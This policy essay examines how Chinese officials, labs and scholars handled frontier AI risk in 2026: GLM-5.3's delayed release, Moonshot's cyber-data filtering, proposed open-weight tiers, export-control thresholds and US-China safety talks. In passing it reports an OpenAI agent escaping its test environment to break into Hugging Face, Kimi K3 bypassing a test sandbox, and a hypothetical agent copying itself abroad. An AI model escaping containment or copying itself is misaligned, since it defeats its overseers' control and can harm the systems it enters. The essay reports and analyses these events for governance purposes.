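In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic began briefing officials in Washington on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, Chinese specialists had discussed frontier risk mostly as something to prepare for. In a May ChinaTalk conversation, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that the subject was already on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials had not decided what they thought of it. He had heard conflicting accounts of their reaction to Mythos. Some officials considered it another cyber problem like those they had handled for years, while others seemed badly shaken.

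Two events that summer made the problem harder to ignore. On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. Chinese companies therefore could not use them to find flaws in their own systems. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

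### The security minister's warning

In a signed essay on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named the American models Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. The essay appeared in a magazine affiliated with the CAC.

The essay covered more than the American models. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, counts six categories of risk in it and notes that Chen began with political security. Chen feared that hostile forces would use synthetic video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. He did not propose slowing AI development.

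Chen's warning about infrastructure concerns frontier risk, since using a model like Mythos to attack a power grid would be severe misuse of a highly capable system. But he located the danger in foreign models. If the problem is that Americans have such a model and China does not, a Chinese model with the same abilities is part of the solution, whereas it needs safeguards too if such a model is dangerous in anyone's hands.

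Lee uses the essay to argue that the Chinese debate sets control against speed, whereas the American one sets safety against speed. She places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control. She places the planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed, because they are carrying out a plan for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Her argument describes Chen well but fits the CAC less well. One day after his essay, the standards committee guided by the CAC published a framework that warns of models from any country deceiving their evaluators.

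### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

By then the Chinese company Z.ai had already decided that one of its own models was a danger. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights (the model's trained parameters) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces the company's own test results.

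| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning real flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, with two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, with six hours | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Its largest improvement over GLM-5.2 was in exploitation, which matters more to an attacker. Z.ai called the ability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected. That is only partly convincing, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai may have wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and been surprised by how well it could attack.

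*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

Screening and monitoring run on the server, so they don't protect downloaded weights, and users can train the refusals away. The two-week delay probably helped defenders more than these safeguards did. Z.ai said its models had found over 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and the delay gave its partners a head start on looking for others. The company admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

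Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. Under the new licence, a company must undergo a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer the model as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The clause applies to giant cloud companies, which already have security departments, and exempts small firms without them. It seems at least as useful for protecting Z.ai's business as for preventing attacks.

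The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, bypassed a British AI Security Institute test environment in August. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) instead credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security.

Moonshot chose a different precaution for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 24 October. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice exercises while keeping the model's general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often. Unlike most of Z.ai's safeguards, this kind stays with the weights when somebody downloads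 them.

K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model it replaced. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever an American company releases a stronger model. It also applies no stricter standard to open models than to closed ones, although a company can cut off a customer it sees using its closed model to attack a hospital.

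The companies took these steps voluntarily, since the CAC's filing test does not cover hacking ability.

### Why China publishes its best models

Chinese support for open weights stems largely from a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimates that China has only 5% of America's computing power, which puts it two years behind (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). If a company publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model on their own machines. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that the chip shortage makes it hard to serve many users while also training the next model. With open weights, users can run the model on their own chips.

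Domestic chipmakers benefit too, because they can adapt their hardware directly to a published model. Openness also helps Chinese companies reach foreign customers. Li Zixuan of Z.ai told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the US market, because Americans would not accept a closed service from a Chinese company.

The argument for open weights most relevant to *anquan* is that they reduce dependence on suppliers. A bank or ministry that rents a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and may suddenly lose access. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country, but the supplier could still cut the customer off. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model offline and train it on classified material. At a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal, Gu Lingyun of Peking University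 described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Openness therefore counts as security in the "controllable" sense of secure supply.

Some scholars also expect Chinese models to bring political influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt them will come to accept the accompanying technical standards and governance norms. He calls this "using technology to carry rules".

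Network defenders also have a practical reason to favor open models. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI agent's intrusion, safeguards on restricted American models blocked its requests for help with the forensic work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. Safeguards that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker hinder defensive work, and an open model lets the investigator avoid that problem.

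### The case for limits

Gu also raised the main objection, that nobody can recall published weights or trace where modified copies go. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that this changes little for China's national security. He said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

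His answer considers only threats on the scale of a rival state. A criminal gang doesn't need to run a thousand copies of a model to hold one hospital to ransom. Running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which Cornelißen calls a brutal hurdle, but this would hinder a hobbyist more than a gang that can rent servers. Axios also reports that researchers found open-source agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

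Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a list of models that developers may not release openly. It would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or could help them find flaws in computer systems. The second criterion would have prevented the open release of GLM-5.3. Every good programming model can find some flaws, so it would also prevent the open release of most useful models unless it set a minimum level of ability.

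At the court's roundtable Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed three tiers:

- Developers could release basic and general-purpose technology after filing it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only to a strictly limited group.

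By late July a commentary account run by state television was explaining this tiered approach to the public. Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on it, though they acknowledge it had not entered legislation. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that continued state support for open models is not guaranteed. Companies already differ in which models they release openly. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen family but has held back Qwen 3 Max.

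The tiers combine two ideas of danger. A model can be "core" because it helps terrorists, which should worry regulators even if only Chinese people can use it. A model can also be "core" because it gives China an advantage over the United States, and such a model becomes a problem only when foreigners get it.

### The export-control draft

Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models in June 2026, in closed meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. RANE reports that officials also considered restricting the funding of start-ups and making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

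Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, in the middle of these talks. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. The next day Xi Jinping praised open source in Shanghai.

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 40 new technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the proposal requires advance registration for specified exports while the final catalogue is pending.

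Two of the draft's AI entries deal directly with cyber misuse. One would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and the other would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The ministries cite the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

The draft's thresholds for large models include 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 operations of training compute (the total number of calculations that go into training). These two thresholds can work very differently, as in the case of Kimi K3.

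1. **Size:** K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE's *China* (2026). It is well over the line.
2. **Compute, if the whole model works on every word:** a common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. With an assumed 30 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 2.8 trillion × 30 trillion, or about 5 × 10^26. K3 would be five times over the line.
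3. **Compute, if only part of the model works on each word:** many very large models are built this way to save chips. If 100 billion parameters were active at a time, the total would be 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10^25. K3 would be at less than a fifth of the limit.

The third case is more likely for a company short of chips. The controls would then cover K3 only if crossing one of the two thresholds is enough.

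GLM-5.3 shows a weakness in the size threshold. Its minimum of 217 gigabytes is about 1.7 trillion bits, so even if each parameter took only one bit, the model would have fewer than 2 trillion parameters. It is almost certainly below the threshold, although Z.ai considered it dangerous enough to hold back. The entry on vulnerability discovery might still apply, depending on whether officials read "tools" to include a general model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, but the answer no longer matters much for GLM-5.3 because it is already on computers around the world.

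### Safety, or keeping technology at home?

The malware entry is the best evidence of a safety motive. The draft bans exports of malware generators instead of licensing them, and China gains little commercially from the ban. The ministries' stated reasons for the cyber entries are also close to the concerns of frontier safety specialists.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the government wants to keep valuable technology in China. The same list includes solar technology, which poses no risk of runaway AI. Yang (2026) reported in July in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* that the planned measures would also target foreign purchases of advanced start-ups. Such purchases move engineers and profits abroad but don't make a start-up's model more dangerous.

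Export rules are also a poor legal tool for frontier safety. They determine who abroad may have a technology, but they don't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, and they leave the same models available to criminals in China. They also don't address an agent that escapes from a Chinese company's servers, because that isn't an export in any useful sense.

The draft is therefore mainly about control over technology, though its cyber entries do address safety. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing is not stopping the release of open models now but is making clear that it can. Concordia AI also concluded in late October that the controls did not mean the end of open weights. Moonshot seems to have agreed, since eight days after the draft came out it promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model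 in the 3-trillion-parameter class, by 4 November.

Public comments closed on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. That gave the Chinese ministries another reason to treat their own list as a bargaining tool. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved when Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

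### "Cold War" tactics

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. He said this would require cooperation with China. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

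The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) notes that Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on chips. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request that China slow down and stay behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it considers AI a core part of its sovereignty.

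Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, and pointed to the sections of TC260's new safety framework on agents, cyber threats and AI that improves itself. The common ground he describes is in the dangers the two sides name. They still disagree about the remedy, since the framework calls innovation and development the first priority and Amodei wanted to delay some development.

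Chinese executives have been more ambivalent. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, while acknowledging the need for balance. Taken literally, this would mean reaching the risks before preparing for them. His doubt was also out of date on cyberattacks, because Z.ai had held back a model over that risk a few weeks earlier.

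Liang Wenfeng has come closer to sharing the concern. Thorbecke cites a warning in a recent DeepSeek paper, which Liang co-wrote, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". This technical warning is a long way from support for a slowdown. Thorbecke also reports that Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If she is right, Xu's developers may already be closer to the risk than he thinks.

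Trump also opposed slowing down, calling efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. The two governments therefore agreed to discuss AI's risks without agreeing to delay its development.

### The talks from May to November

An earlier dialogue on AI began in Geneva in May 2024 and led that November to a joint statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed after Trump took office. Asia Society says this was mainly because the dialogue's staff were generalist diplomats and White House officials without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

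Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two "AI superpowers" would work on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a way to find a common enemy, since terrorists and criminals threaten both countries and neither government has to discuss its own weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry was less specific in its statement of 19 May, where it spoke of promoting AI's development and governance for the common welfare.

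Officials returned to the subject during trade consultations in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

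| Meeting | What the American side raised | What the Chinese side raised |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Criminals and terrorists obtaining advanced models | Development and governance in general |
| Washington, September | A channel for serious incidents | Misuse and abuse; human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Testing before release; incident alerts; autonomous military action | AI security risks; human control |

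Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

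The clearest result concerned military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends the 2024 nuclear statement to a much wider range of decisions. But it covers only military use, so it wouldn't stop a civilian model from copying itself or helping someone grow a pathogen.

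China's phrase "human control" is as broad as it was in Xi's Shanghai speech. The American list is more concrete but changes from one meeting to the next. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said criminals or others were using them in cyberattacks. The Chinese government has likewise described American models as a threat to its computers.

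That makes cyber misuse a difficult place to start, although it is the frontier risk both sides recognise most clearly. Asia Society notes that American officials already accuse China of hacking their critical infrastructure. It suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear misuse might be an easier place to start, because neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties. Sheehan is less sure that Beijing sees the danger the same way, and suggests in the ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese officials worry less than Americans do about foreign terrorists and more about the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, disagrees. He thinks Chinese leaders habitually plan for the worst and have doubted these risks mainly because they doubted what AI could add to them.

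Sheehan would prioritize technical talks about testing. Chinese laboratories face heavy compliance work on content and do much less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American ones, so shared methods could make Chinese models safer for everyone. But a good test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build that ability. He thinks the two sides could still exchange fairly general information about how they test.

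The incident channel may not deliver warnings in time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. China's guide for AI incidents grades them by harm, so if a Chinese AI agent had copied itself to a server in Singapore but not yet done damage, Beijing might not hear of it in time to warn Washington. Even a prompt warning depends on someone answering. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined to answer.
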